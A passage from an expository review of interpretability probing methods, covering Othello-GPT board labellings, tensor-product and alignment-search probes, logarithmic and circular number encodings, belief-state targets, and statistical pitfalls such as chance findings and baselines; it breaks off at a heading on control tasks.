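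Moves onto occupied squares were the hardest to classify, with an F1 score of 0.64, even though occupancy is one of the easiest facts to read from the network. One likely reason is that the target is a sum of products. "The latest move went to an occupied square" is true if the move was A1 and A1 was occupied, or the move was A2 and A2 was occupied, and so on for every square. A single linear probe can read this only if the network has already computed the products. The training data also contained no illegal moves, so the probes may partly detect unfamiliar input.

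### Tensor-product probes

An ordinary linear probe for the Othello board learns 192 directions, three for each square, and nothing connects "mine on D4" with "mine on E4". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* tests whether the directions share parts. Its probe learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each of the three labels, and a linear map M that turns the activation x into a small matrix. The score for square s and label c is

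score(s, c) = r_s · M(x) f_c

The probe has to use the same "mine" vector on every square. With square vectors of length 52 and label vectors of length 2, it has 56,582 parameters, compared with the linear probe's 98,304, and still classifies 99% of squares correctly.

Any redundant set of directions would allow some of this saving. To check how much, the researchers compressed the linear probe by the standard method, which keeps only its most important dimensions. With as many parameters as the tensor-product probe, the compressed probe reached only 85%, so the split into square and label captures something more specific than redundancy. They also used the tensor-product probe to edit the network's encoding of the board, changing one or several squares at once, and the predicted moves matched the edited board with almost no errors.

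The vectors for the three labels (empty, mine and theirs) span at least two dimensions, one separating empty from occupied squares and another separating mine from theirs. This suggests that the three-way label combines two separate variables, occupancy and ownership.

The square vectors reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are also its neighbours on the board. The share is far lower for two comparison probes, one trained on randomly coloured boards and the other on artificial activations with no board layout built in. The row and column distances between two squares account for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are, compared with 3% and 24% for the two comparison probes.

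Cao and colleagues independently fitted the same kind of probe and got 99.2%, compared with 99.4% for a linear probe. They also found that the angle between label vectors was 131° in one training run and 105° in another with equal accuracy. Stretching the label vectors and undoing the stretch inside M leaves every score the same, so the data don't determine the angle. The same argument applies to the square vectors. The comparison probes make it less likely that the board layout comes from the training method alone, but the scores by themselves don't determine that layout.

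A tensor-product probe doesn't help choose between black/white and mine/theirs. With r and f fixed, its score is a linear function of x, so it can't decode anything that an ordinary linear probe can't. The researchers still have to supply the labels and guess the structure, here that the board consists of squares and colours. They acknowledge this limitation and don't claim that the network itself represents the board as a tensor product.

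### Learned alignment searches

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called distributed alignment search. The researcher first writes a small program that solves the same task as the network and names its intermediate variables. The researcher then uses an optimiser to search for the part of the network's activations that plays the role of each variable.

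The search relies on swaps, in which the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the activations from one run into the other, and compares the network's output with what the program would output if one of its variables had been copied in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the two outputs agree. The method rotates the activations, swaps some of the rotated dimensions and rotates back, so the copied part doesn't have to be a set of neurons. Gradient descent trains the rotation while the network stays fixed.

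A toy network for "p and q" shows why the rotation matters. Its weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden units mixes p and q. Copying one unit's value from one run to another can therefore give the wrong output. If we rotate the units back by 20 degrees, one dimension holds p and the other holds q, and swapping either dimension between runs always has the same effect as swapping that variable in the program.

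Geiger and colleagues then trained a network to decide whether (w = x) = (y = z), that is, whether both pairs contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. The network computed the two equalities first. The search found a rotation with 100% agreement, compared with 73% for the best match with groups of individual neurons. A program whose variable was the identity of the first object got only about 50%, which is chance. These figures come from the best of three runs, measured on the data used to fit the rotation.

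Their second experiment shows how a wrong target can pass the test. They used a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The program had one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentence is negated, and the search again reached 100%. But they could split the part of the activations that matched the first variable almost perfectly into the identity of one word and the identity of the other. That part stored the two words, and a later step could work out the relation from them.

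This is the same ambiguity as in Othello, where a nonlinear probe reads black and white from two simpler facts. In this case the swaps had confirmed the variable, and only a further search for its parts exposed the ambiguity. Geiger and colleagues also ran the method on untrained networks that performed at chance. The search found nothing in small networks, but when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, it happened to find ways to steer the output.

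The researcher therefore chooses the variable, and the search finds where it is stored. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies the method as "what-then-where" for this reason. For Othello, the researcher would have to write one program that uses black and white and another that uses mine and theirs, then compare their scores. The method also assumes that the network stores each variable in its own set of perpendicular dimensions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states this assumption and adds that any remaining dimensions must be irrelevant to the network's behaviour. The original version also requires the researcher to set the number of dimensions per variable, whereas the version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns that number during the search.

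### Comparing networks without labels

The last approach compares networks with each other, without specifying any target variables. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* compares Othello-trained language models using a method developed for matching the vocabularies of two languages. It avoids probes because a probe can pick up accidental correlations and doesn't show how a network arranges its information overall.

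They took two models' final-layer activations on the same games and fitted a linear map from one set to the other. In one version, they paired activations from the same move of the same game. In the other, they used no pairs and matched the two sets by their overall shape. After mapping, GPT-2 and BART activations had a cosine similarity of 93.1% on randomly generated games with pairs and 91.3% without. For LLaMA-2 and Mistral, the figures were 74.2% and 72.6%.

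These scores are high, but it isn't clear how much of the similarity comes from how the models represent the board. The comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games the top prediction of such models was still illegal 24% to 38% of the time. Models that make illegal predictions so often can't share an accurate representation of the board. They receive the same inputs, though, so part of the similarity could come from simple features like the latest move and how far the game has progressed.

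The method also assumes that a linear map is the right way to compare two networks. The map would match them equally well if both stored mine/theirs along a direction or if both stored black/white that way. So a high score could show that two networks share an encoding, but someone would still have to propose labels to find out what it is.

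## When the state is a quantity: scales, digits, angles and probabilities

In Othello, converting black and white into "mine" and "theirs" requires knowing whose turn it is. Many other facts a network might track are quantities, such as the size of a number, a digit or a probability. Two descriptions of a quantity often differ only by a fixed formula, such as a logarithm, so a nonlinear probe can learn the conversion from the activations alone. A linear probe can't learn a nonlinear conversion, so its score depends on which description the researcher asks it to predict.

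### Raw and logarithmic scales

Suppose a network writes log₁₀ n along one direction, and a researcher probes it with the numbers 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. A linear probe can recover log₁₀ n exactly. The best linear probe for n itself predicts 309 log₁₀ n − 185, which gives −185 when n is 1.

| n | Reading (log₁₀ n) | Best linear estimate of n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −185 |
| 10 | 1 | 123 |
| 100 | 2 | 432 |
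| 1,000 | 3 | 741 |

The probe for n has an R² of 0.68, but it misses every number by a wide margin. For numbers spaced evenly from 100 to 200, the R² rises to 0.99, because a logarithm is nearly straight over such a short range. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is one reason researchers often find that language models encode numbers linearly.

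Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, fitted linear probes to three open language models as they read addition questions about numbers of 2 to 10 digits. Despite the title, the target was always log₂ of the number, because the raw values covered too wide a range for a stable regression. The probes had a high R² at every layer, and probes with 256 hidden units did no better. This supports a linear code for the logarithm. If the logarithm varies linearly along a direction, the value can't also vary linearly along it over nine orders of magnitude.

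The high R² should also be compared with what a probe could achieve from the number's length alone, which is easy to pick up because these models read a long number one digit at a time. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, a probe that knew only the number of digits and guessed the average logarithm for that length would have an R² of about 0.99, yet its guesses would typically be off by a factor of 1.8. As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained probes to predict a random number with the same length as the actual number. These had larger errors than the probes for the actual number, so the activations contain more than the length. The probes for the actual number were still imprecise, with fewer than half of their estimates within 1% of the true value at every layer.

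Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, also used log₂ as the target. They tested models on which of two numbers is larger, with one of the two in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² against 580. For the language model Mistral-7B, a linear probe reached an R² above 0.998, with a median error of about 2.3%. But a probe trained only on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. On numbers in scientific papers, the R² was 0.51. The researchers suggest that numbers play many roles in real papers and that the network may represent different roles in different subspaces. If so, log₂ is the right scale but the direction depends on context, which could be tested by splitting the data by role.

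Their work also shows how a target can suit one token better than another. To compare two numbers a and b, a researcher can probe for log₂ a and log₂ b at the number tokens and subtract, or probe for log₂(a/b) at the end of the question. Both methods estimate the same quantity, but the ratio probe picked the larger number more accurately in every model, especially when a and b were close.

### Fitting both scales to the same activations

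Zhu and colleagues used the logarithm throughout, so we can't tell from their scores how much worse the raw scale would have done. AlQuabeh and colleagues compared two ways of reducing the activations to a single line. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels and finds the direction along which the activations vary most. Partial least squares (PLS) looks for a direction that follows a target, here the raw number. They grouped numbers close to successive powers of ten and measured how much the gap between neighbouring groups grows along the line. A growth factor of 10 means the line follows the raw value, and a factor of 1 means it follows the logarithm.

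| Model | Growth factor, no labels (PCA) | Growth factor, fitted to raw values (PLS) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Without labels, the spacing is close to logarithmic or even more compressed. With the raw value as the target, the factor is higher in every model, because the method favours whatever in the activations grows like the raw value, but it stays below 3 in four of the six models. The Mistral figure is very uncertain (standard deviation 8.28), and the PCA line for LLaMA-3.1-8B barely keeps the numbers in order.

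Length is a possible confound here too. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with strings of random letters that matched the numbers in token count. In most models, the PCA line ordered these strings less well than the numbers, but in Pythia and Mistral it ordered them almost as well.

The most direct comparison of the two scales comes from Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, a preprint by a single independent researcher. Cacioli took 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, placed each in five short sentences and averaged the activations. He then measured the distance d between the activations for every pair of numbers and fitted two formulas with the same number of free parameters:

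d = a + b |n₁ − n₂|

d = a + b |log n₁ − log n₂|

At the best layers of Llama-3-8B, the logarithmic formula had an R² of 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for the raw formula. The raw formula did not fit better at any tested layer of Llama or Mistral. Differences in token count can't explain the Llama result, since 25 of the 26 numbers are single tokens in that model.

Linear probe scores couldn't have settled the question on this data, because with 4,096 dimensions and only 26 numbers a probe fits perfectly at every layer. Cacioli's result doesn't single out the logarithm, because any smooth compression of the number line would give similar distances. His study agrees with that of Zhu and colleagues, whose target was the logarithm. But he says they found that a linear target beats a logarithmic one, and he presents his method as resolving the conflict.

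One explanation for the logarithm is that small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. Cacioli counted six million integers in web pages and found that the frequency of an integer n falls roughly as n to the power −0.77. A system with limited capacity does best to devote more of it to common values, which leads to a roughly logarithmic scale. He notes that this evidence is only correlational, because he didn't vary the training text.

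### Digits on a circle

A logarithmic encoding can't explain how a model adds 132 and 238 exactly, since an error of 1% makes the answer wrong. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with the errors Llama 3 8B makes. When it added several small numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. For a sum of 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831, although 831 is closer in value. These errors suggest that the model handles each digit separately rather than working with one noisy value.

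They therefore changed the target from the number to its digits. Each digit t in base b became a point on a circle:

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

In base 10, a circular encoding arranges the digits like the numbers on a clock face, with 9 next to 0. For each digit position, Levy and Geva trained a linear map from the activations to the two coordinates, then turned the predicted point back into a digit. They used the numbers up to 2,000 and held out 200 for testing. The probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third onwards. Treating the whole number as a single digit in base 2,000 gave the right answer less than 1% of the time, and accuracy in most other bases was below 20%.

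Llama 3 reads each number up to 999 as one token, so its input doesn't force it to separate the digits. The probes for single digits and for whole numbers both use a circle. In base 2,000, which treats the whole number as one digit, neighbouring values are only 0.18 degrees apart, so the probe needs extreme precision to pick the right one. Levy and Geva say that ordinary linear probes followed the same trends but were less accurate.

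The cosine and sine are better targets than the digit's value. Suppose the activations contain the two coordinates exactly, and a linear probe has to predict the digit as a number.

| Digit | Cosine | Sine | Best linear estimate of the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| 3 | −0.31 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.59 | 3.5 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 5.5 |
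| 6 | −0.81 | −0.59 | 7.1 |
| 7 | −0.31 | −0.95 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 0.31 | −0.95 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 0.81 | −0.59 | 5.5 |

The estimates have an R² of 0.63 and can't tell 0 from 4 or 5 from 9. Probing for the angle doesn't help, because the angle is just 36 degrees times the digit, an affine relabelling. A linear function has to rise steadily in one direction across the circle, while the digit climbs all the way round and then drops from 9 back to 0. The conversion from the coordinates to the digit needs an arctangent, which isn't linear:

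t = (10 / 2π) × atan2(sine, cosine)

A linear probe can still recover the digit if it treats the ten digits as ten classes. It gives digit k the score cos(2πk/10) × cosine + sin(2πk/10) × sine, which is highest for the correct digit. So whether the digit is linearly decodable from a circle depends on whether the researcher calls it a number or a category. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) includes both kinds of probe, a regression that rounds to the nearest digit and a classifier with ten outputs, alongside a circular probe and a two-layer one. <br>

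*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* also finds that the digits form clearer clusters, in a more circular layout, at deeper layers.

A linear probe can't recover some other facts from the same circle, such as whether the digit is even. The points for the even digits average to the centre of the circle, and so do the points for the odd digits. By the equal-means theorem, a linear probe that sees only this circle can't do better than a constant guess.

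Networks don't always learn such circles. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained transformers on addition and probed the learned vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. After training on nine-digit sums, a circular probe found the last digit with 84% accuracy. After training on three-digit sums, its accuracy was 11%, compared with 10% for chance.

### Modular addition and the helix

On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. This is modular addition, where the count returns to zero whenever it reaches a fixed number p. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, summarise earlier work by Nanda and others on a transformer that learned this task from scratch. The network represented each input as a rotation around a circle, then combined the two rotations.

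The circle suits the task because adding angles takes care of the wrapping. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five hours is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. With α = 2πa/p and β = 2πb/p for the inputs a and b, the position of the sum is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The network can therefore compute the answer from products of the coordinates. A researcher who probed for a and b as plain numbers would get the poor fit shown in the digit table.

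In ordinary language models, numbers seem to lie on both a line and a circle. According to Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that a language model's representations combine linear and periodic parts into something like a helix. With a single period of 10, the idea is

x = n u + cos(2πn/10) v + sin(2πn/10) w

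where u, v and w are fixed directions. This is a spiral staircase with ten steps to a turn, so 7, 17 and 27 are directly above one another. A probe for n reads the height and a probe for the last digit reads the position around the staircase. Both succeed, so a good linear fit for n is no evidence against a circle in the same activations. Nor does the height conflict with a logarithmic scale, if the numbers cover a short enough range.

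Kadlčík and colleagues compared several targets on the same activations, the input vectors for 0 to 999 in models from three families. One probe predicted the number, one its logarithm, one a list of sines and cosines at different frequencies, and one the binary digits. They tested each probe on unseen numbers and counted only the exact integer as correct. The sines and cosines consistently did best, with close to perfect accuracy in most models. The probes for the number and its logarithm each use only one direction, so they were bound to do poorly on exact values. The binary probe is a fairer comparison, since it has the same form as the sine and cosine probe and differs only in how it encodes the number.

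The exception was OLMo 2 32B, where the sine and cosine probe did poorly. The model itself got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so it must encode numbers precisely in some other way.

Štefánik and colleagues extended the test to the hidden layers and to numbers in everyday text, such as recipes and medical notes. The sine and cosine probes were more than 80% accurate in all but two of the cases tested. Probes trained on everyday text also worked on artificial sums, but those trained on the sums did much worse on everyday text.

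Cacioli found signs of both codes. The logarithm explained 55% to 63% of the variation in his distances, and the number of digits explained another 8% to 15%. He planned to look for periodic patterns only if his other formulas fitted badly, and they didn't, so his study doesn't rule out the circles.

### Probabilities of hidden states

In Othello and chess, the moves determine the board. In many other settings they don't, because part of the world is hidden or random. A probe for the true hidden state is then bound to make mistakes, even if the network uses its input perfectly. A better target may be the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything seen so far:

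b(s) = P(state = s | history)

For a game like Othello, one state has probability 1 and the rest have 0, so the belief state reduces to the board.

With three possible states, a belief is three probabilities that add up to 1, such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). All such triples form a triangle called a simplex. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for complete uncertainty. Each new observation moves the belief to another point in the triangle by Bayes' rule. If each observation maps the whole triangle into a smaller part of itself, repeating this many times leaves a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

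Shai, Riechers and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, tested whether a network contains this pattern. They trained transformers to predict sequences from random processes with hidden states, recorded the residual stream at every position for all inputs, and used linear regression to find the plane that best matched the beliefs. For a process called Mess3, whose beliefs form a fractal, the points in that plane closely resembled the predicted pattern. The match improved as the network's prediction loss fell.

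The belief and the hidden state are closely related as targets. Averaged over everything that could have produced the same history, the label "the state is s" (1 for yes, 0 for no) equals b(s). For a probe whose errors are squared, the average error on the true state is therefore the error on the belief plus a fixed amount:

E[(label − w·x)²] = E[(b − w·x)²] + E[b(1 − b)]

The last term doesn't depend on the probe, so with enough data both targets lead to the same weights, but the scores can be very different. Suppose there are two states and the evidence always leaves the belief at 0.8 or 0.2, equally often. A probe that reads this belief perfectly has an R² of 1 for the belief but only 0.36 for the true state, and it guesses the state correctly 80% of the time. A researcher who didn't compute the belief might wrongly conclude that the network tracks the state badly.

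### Probability or log-odds

A belief can also be expressed on more than one scale. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a player who watches tosses of one of two coins and has to work out which coin it is. Suppose coin A lands heads three times in four, coin B lands heads one time in four, and both are equally likely at the start. Each head multiplies the odds of coin A by 3, and each tail divides them by 3.

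| Heads minus tails | Odds of coin A | Log-odds | Probability of coin A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.30 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 81 | 4.39 | 0.99 |

The log-odds, η = ln(b / (1 − b)), grow by the same amount with each head, while the probability b flattens out as it nears 1. If a network encodes one of them linearly along a direction, the other is a curved function of position along that direction.

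Theory gives reasons for both. Kamel and colleagues point out that evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, which fits a residual stream that layers update by addition. They also prove that the probability of any future event F is linear in the belief:

P(F | history) = Σ b(s) v(s)

where v(s) is the chance of F if the hidden state is s. They conclude that a linear probe should work for such predictions if the network holds its belief state in the residual stream. This follows only if the network stores the probabilities themselves, up to an affine change. If it stores log-odds, as in their coin example, a linear probe will miss the predictions by some amount. The result from Shai and colleagues favours probabilities, at least in the processes they studied.

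### Poker

Kamel and colleagues trained a small transformer with GPT-2's architecture on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. Each player sees their own two cards and the shared cards, but not the other players' cards. The researchers then probed the network for two quite different facts.

The category of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, follows from cards the player can see. A linear probe identified it with about 80% accuracy and a nonlinear probe with about 98%. The gap resembles the one in Othello, and here too a different target, the number of cards of each rank, might close it. A hand contains a pair if it has two kings, or two queens, and so on, which a linear probe can't easily compute from the separate cards. The number of cards of each rank is a simple sum, and a nonlinear probe could compute the category from those counts. The study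 doesn't report probes for the counts.

The player's chance of winning depends on hidden cards, so it summarizes the belief state. Kamel and colleagues estimated it by simulation and trained a nonlinear probe to predict it with the other players' cards hidden. The predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimates, which corresponds to about 35% of the variance. The score was highest in the earliest layers and fell after that.

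This is weak evidence for a belief state. The study gives no linear score for the chance of winning, although the proof supports using linear probes. It also reports no probe on an untrained network, and a nonlinear probe on an early layer might itself compute much of the answer from the visible cards. The researchers noticed triangular patterns in plots of the activations, similar to those of Shai and colleagues, and suggest that the corners may represent confident beliefs about the hand, but they leave this to future work.

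### Distance or its square

In the gravity example, which Nanda and colleagues credit to Wattenberg, a neuron holds the squared distance between two bodies. A researcher who probed it for distance might not notice that the relationship is curved. If the distances are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, a straight-line fit for distance has an R² of 0.94, which many researchers would report as linear. A plot of the neuron's activation against distance would show the curve.

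Which variable is more natural depends on the calculation. Newton's law, F = G m₁m₂ / r², uses the square of the distance r, which is a reason to prefer r² to r. By the same argument, 1/r² is better still, since the force is proportional to it. A network could also compute the force by adding logarithms:

log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r

If the probe's target were a logarithm, the choice between distance r and its square would not matter, because log r² is 2 log r and a linear probe fits both equally well.

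With so many formulas available, a researcher can find one that straightens almost any single curve, so a good fit means more if they chose the formula before seeing the scores. Some encodings stay curved on every scale. Both "linear in the squared distance" and "a nonlinear representation of distance" are accurate descriptions of the neuron in the example, whichever variable one considers natural, but the second leaves out that a simpler description exists.

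## Comparing candidate targets without overfitting

If researchers may choose any target they like, they can make every encoding look linear. For example, they could take a linear probe that fails on black and white and use its own answers as the new target, on which it would score 100%. Less obviously, they could use all 512 numbers in the residual stream as the target. A linear probe recovers these perfectly by copying them, and they also describe the board, because Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe can recover the board from them. By this reasoning, any encoding that some probe can read is linear under at least one description of the world state. Confirming that an encoding is "linear under some labelling" therefore teaches us nothing, because no experiment could refute it.

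### Conditions on a target

Researchers usually claim something narrower. For example, Nanda claimed that Othello-GPT linearly encodes whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, which an experiment could have refuted. Unlike the artificial targets, his is short to state, he fixed it before testing it, and it is related to the task.

The "mine or theirs" target can be defined in one sentence, and a program can compute it from the moves without the network. Computing the residual stream would require the network's millions of weights. A short definition also limits how many alternatives a researcher could have tried. Ten yes-or-no choices allow only 1,024 targets, whereas 512 adjustable weights could fit almost any pattern by accident.

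If a researcher keeps adjusting the target until a probe succeeds, the success is partly a result of that search. Nanda got the idea of labelling discs as the current player's or the opponent's from studying a neuron, then trained new linear probes to test it. Those probes would have failed if Othello-GPT had stored only absolute colour and the player to move.

Because the symmetry argument is based on the task, it gives a reason to expect the same labels to work for other networks trained on Othello. A target without such a reason might work only because of a quirk of one network.

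According to Nanda, Chris Olah pre-registered the prediction that a linear representation lay beneath the nonlinear probe's success. The prediction was risky because Li and colleagues' successful edits seemed to favour a nonlinear code. But as Nanda reports it, the prediction did not specify a variable, so a failed search would not have refuted it. The next candidate might still have worked. The result therefore supports the general expectation that networks store facts as directions, but the prediction could not have been used to choose which labels to try.

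### Unrestricted maps

The same difficulty arises when the target is fixed but the method for finding it in the activations is too flexible. Distributed alignment search, described earlier, looks for a variable by rotating the activations, which is a linear map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the map can be any invertible function.

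They proved that, under fairly weak conditions, such a map can align any network with any algorithm. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every output from some activation. Roughly speaking, the map can then identify the input from its activation, run the algorithm itself, and choose an activation that makes the network produce the required output, so the network contributes little more than a code for the input.

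Sutter and colleagues' experiments agree with the proof. On Geiger and colleagues' task, deciding whether two pairs are both equal or both unequal, nonlinear maps reached more than 80% agreement with the algorithm on untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences like "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Their maps reached 100% agreement on models with random weights and could also align the smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

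Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, but those who allow any map can't tell a good alignment from an uninformative one. They also found that simpler maps were enough for perfect agreement as training progressed, which suggests a way to compare maps but doesn't fully solve the problem.

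The dilemma applies to relabelling because a conversion can be done in the probe or in the target. A nonlinear probe can predict black and white by multiplying ownership by the player to move. If the researcher does this multiplication in the labels instead, a linear probe is enough. A fair comparison between targets therefore has to count the complexity of both the labels and the probe.

### Chance finds

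Even simple, sensible candidates can succeed by luck if a researcher tries enough of them. Suppose a target is useless and its two labels are equally common. On 1,000 independent test items, a probe for it scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/1000), or 1.6 percentage points. If the researcher tries 50 such targets and keeps the best, its score will be about 3.6 points above chance on average, or 2.25 standard deviations.

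| Useless targets tried | Average lead of the best, 1,000 test items | Average lead of the best, 100 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 points | 7.7 points |
| 50 | 3.6 points | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 5.1 points | 16 points |
| 1,000,000 | 7.7 points | 24 points |

Relabelling the Othello board raised the linear probe's accuracy by about 25 percentage points. With 1,000 independent items, a researcher would need to try more than 10⁵⁰ useless candidates to expect a gain that large by luck. With only 100 items, an automated search through a million candidates could match it by luck. Real candidates tend to resemble one another, so the largest chance gain among them is smaller than the table suggests.

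These figures apply to items that the probe has not seen. On the data that the researcher used to fit the probe, luck goes much further. Cover's theorem, from 1965, gives the share of all possible two-way labellings of n points that a flat boundary through the origin can separate perfectly in d dimensions:

share = [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the theorem assumes that the points have no special alignments. The share equals the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For the 512 dimensions of Othello-GPT's residual stream, the share falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over a narrow range of n.

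| Number of points | Chance that a linear probe can fit random labels perfectly |
|---|---|
| up to 512 | 100% |
| 900 | over 99.99% |
| 950 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 78% |
| 1,024 | 50% |
| 1,050 | 21% |
| 1,100 | 1% |

A researcher who fits a linear probe perfectly to 900 positions has therefore learned nothing about the target, since the same probe would almost certainly have fitted labels chosen by coin toss.

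### Squares from one game

The number of independent items is usually much smaller than the number of predictions. One Othello move can flip several discs at once, and the next position repeats most of the board. If the network encodes a row of discs incorrectly, the probe will misclassify several squares over several moves.

*How High Is 0.6?* gives enough figures to estimate the size of this effect. It tested its probes on all 64 squares in eight positions from each of 200 games, about 102,000 predictions in total, and computed confidence intervals by resampling whole games. For the nonlinear probe on black and white, the interval is 88.7% to 89.7%, or about half a point either side. If every prediction were independent, it would be about 0.2 points either side. By this rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, the predictions are about as informative as 15,000 independent ones. For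 the nonlinear probe on mine and theirs, they are only about as informative as 3,000, probably because its few errors come mostly from a few games.

Researchers should split their data into training and test sets by game, not by position. Suppose the target is one coin toss per game, repeated at every move. If the middle of a game is in the training data and its end is in the test data, a probe could learn to recognise the game and score well above chance, even though the target is random. Splitting by game would bring the score back to about 50%.

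### Easier targets

A gain of 25 points on a large test set is too large to be luck, but it could come from an easier target. If a researcher replaced "black, white or empty" with "occupied or empty", the linear probe's accuracy would rise from 75% to about 99%. This would match the gain from player-relative labels and would persist on new games. But occupancy can be read from the list of moves, so the higher accuracy would not be evidence that the network had computed anything. The "mine" and "theirs" labels might be easier in the same way, and probe accuracy alone can't rule this out.

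*How High Is 0.6?* measures this by placing each score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor works as before, except that the paper states exactly which simple features a decoder may use. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the paper reports how much of it a probe recovers:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

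In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, since the moves determine the board. For the floor, the paper uses three feature sets, none of which involves working out any flips. The "position" set contains only the move number and the square's location. The "recency" set adds whether either player used the square in the last four moves, which player did, and the square's distance from the latest move. The "placement" set also includes whether the player about to move or their opponent played on the square, and how long ago. This last set gives a decoder the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour.

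The paper fitted several kinds of decoder to these features, including nonlinear ones, and kept whichever did best on a separate set of games. The table gives the floors and the share of the headroom each probe recovered.

| Floor features | Floor, black/white | Linear share | Nonlinear share | Floor, mine/theirs | Linear share | Nonlinear share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 62% | 33% | 72% | 62% | 96% | 96% |
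| Recency | 66% | 24% | 68% | 66% | 96% | 95% |
| Placement | 80% | −30% | 45% | 81% | 92% | 92% |

The floors for the two labellings are within a point of each other in every row. Mine and theirs are therefore no easier than black and white to guess from simple features, so this can't explain their higher probe score. The linear probe for black and white scores 74.5%, which is below the placement floor, so its share of the headroom is negative. The linear probe for mine and theirs scores 98.6% and recovers 92% of the headroom, so it must be decoding the effect of flips from the activations.

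The result is slightly less clear if the floor uses only linear decoders. Given the placement features, these decoders reach 76% on black and white and 80% on mine and theirs. The new labels are therefore about 4 points easier to decode linearly, which leaves roughly 20 of the 24-point gain between the two probes unexplained by easier labels.

A floor also depends on which features the researcher thought of. The paper acknowledges that a decoder with a rough method for estimating flips would do better, which would lower the share of headroom the probes recover. For example, if someone found simple features that reached 95% on mine and theirs, the linear probe, at 98.6%, would still recover 72% of the remaining headroom. The paper's probe scores may also be too low, because the probes were trained on only about 4,700 positions per square.

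For other targets the ceiling can be well below 1, and then raw scores mislead in the opposite direction. In another experiment in the same paper, a transformer estimates an effect by pooling several noisy studies that differ by a hidden amount. The probe's target is the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on that hidden amount. When the test data became noisier, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible score from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The network recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it, so the lower raw score did not reflect a worse encoding. Comparing two candidate targets by raw score could mislead a researcher in the same way if one of them depends more on hidden facts.

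Comparison with a baseline can also weaken a published claim without any change of labels. Linear probes on the largest version of the language model Llama-2 predict the locations of places in New York City with an R² of 0.36. Predicting the locations from short strings of letters in the places' names, without a language model, gives 0.33 (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). The probe score is therefore weak evidence that the model contains a map of the city.

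### Control tasks

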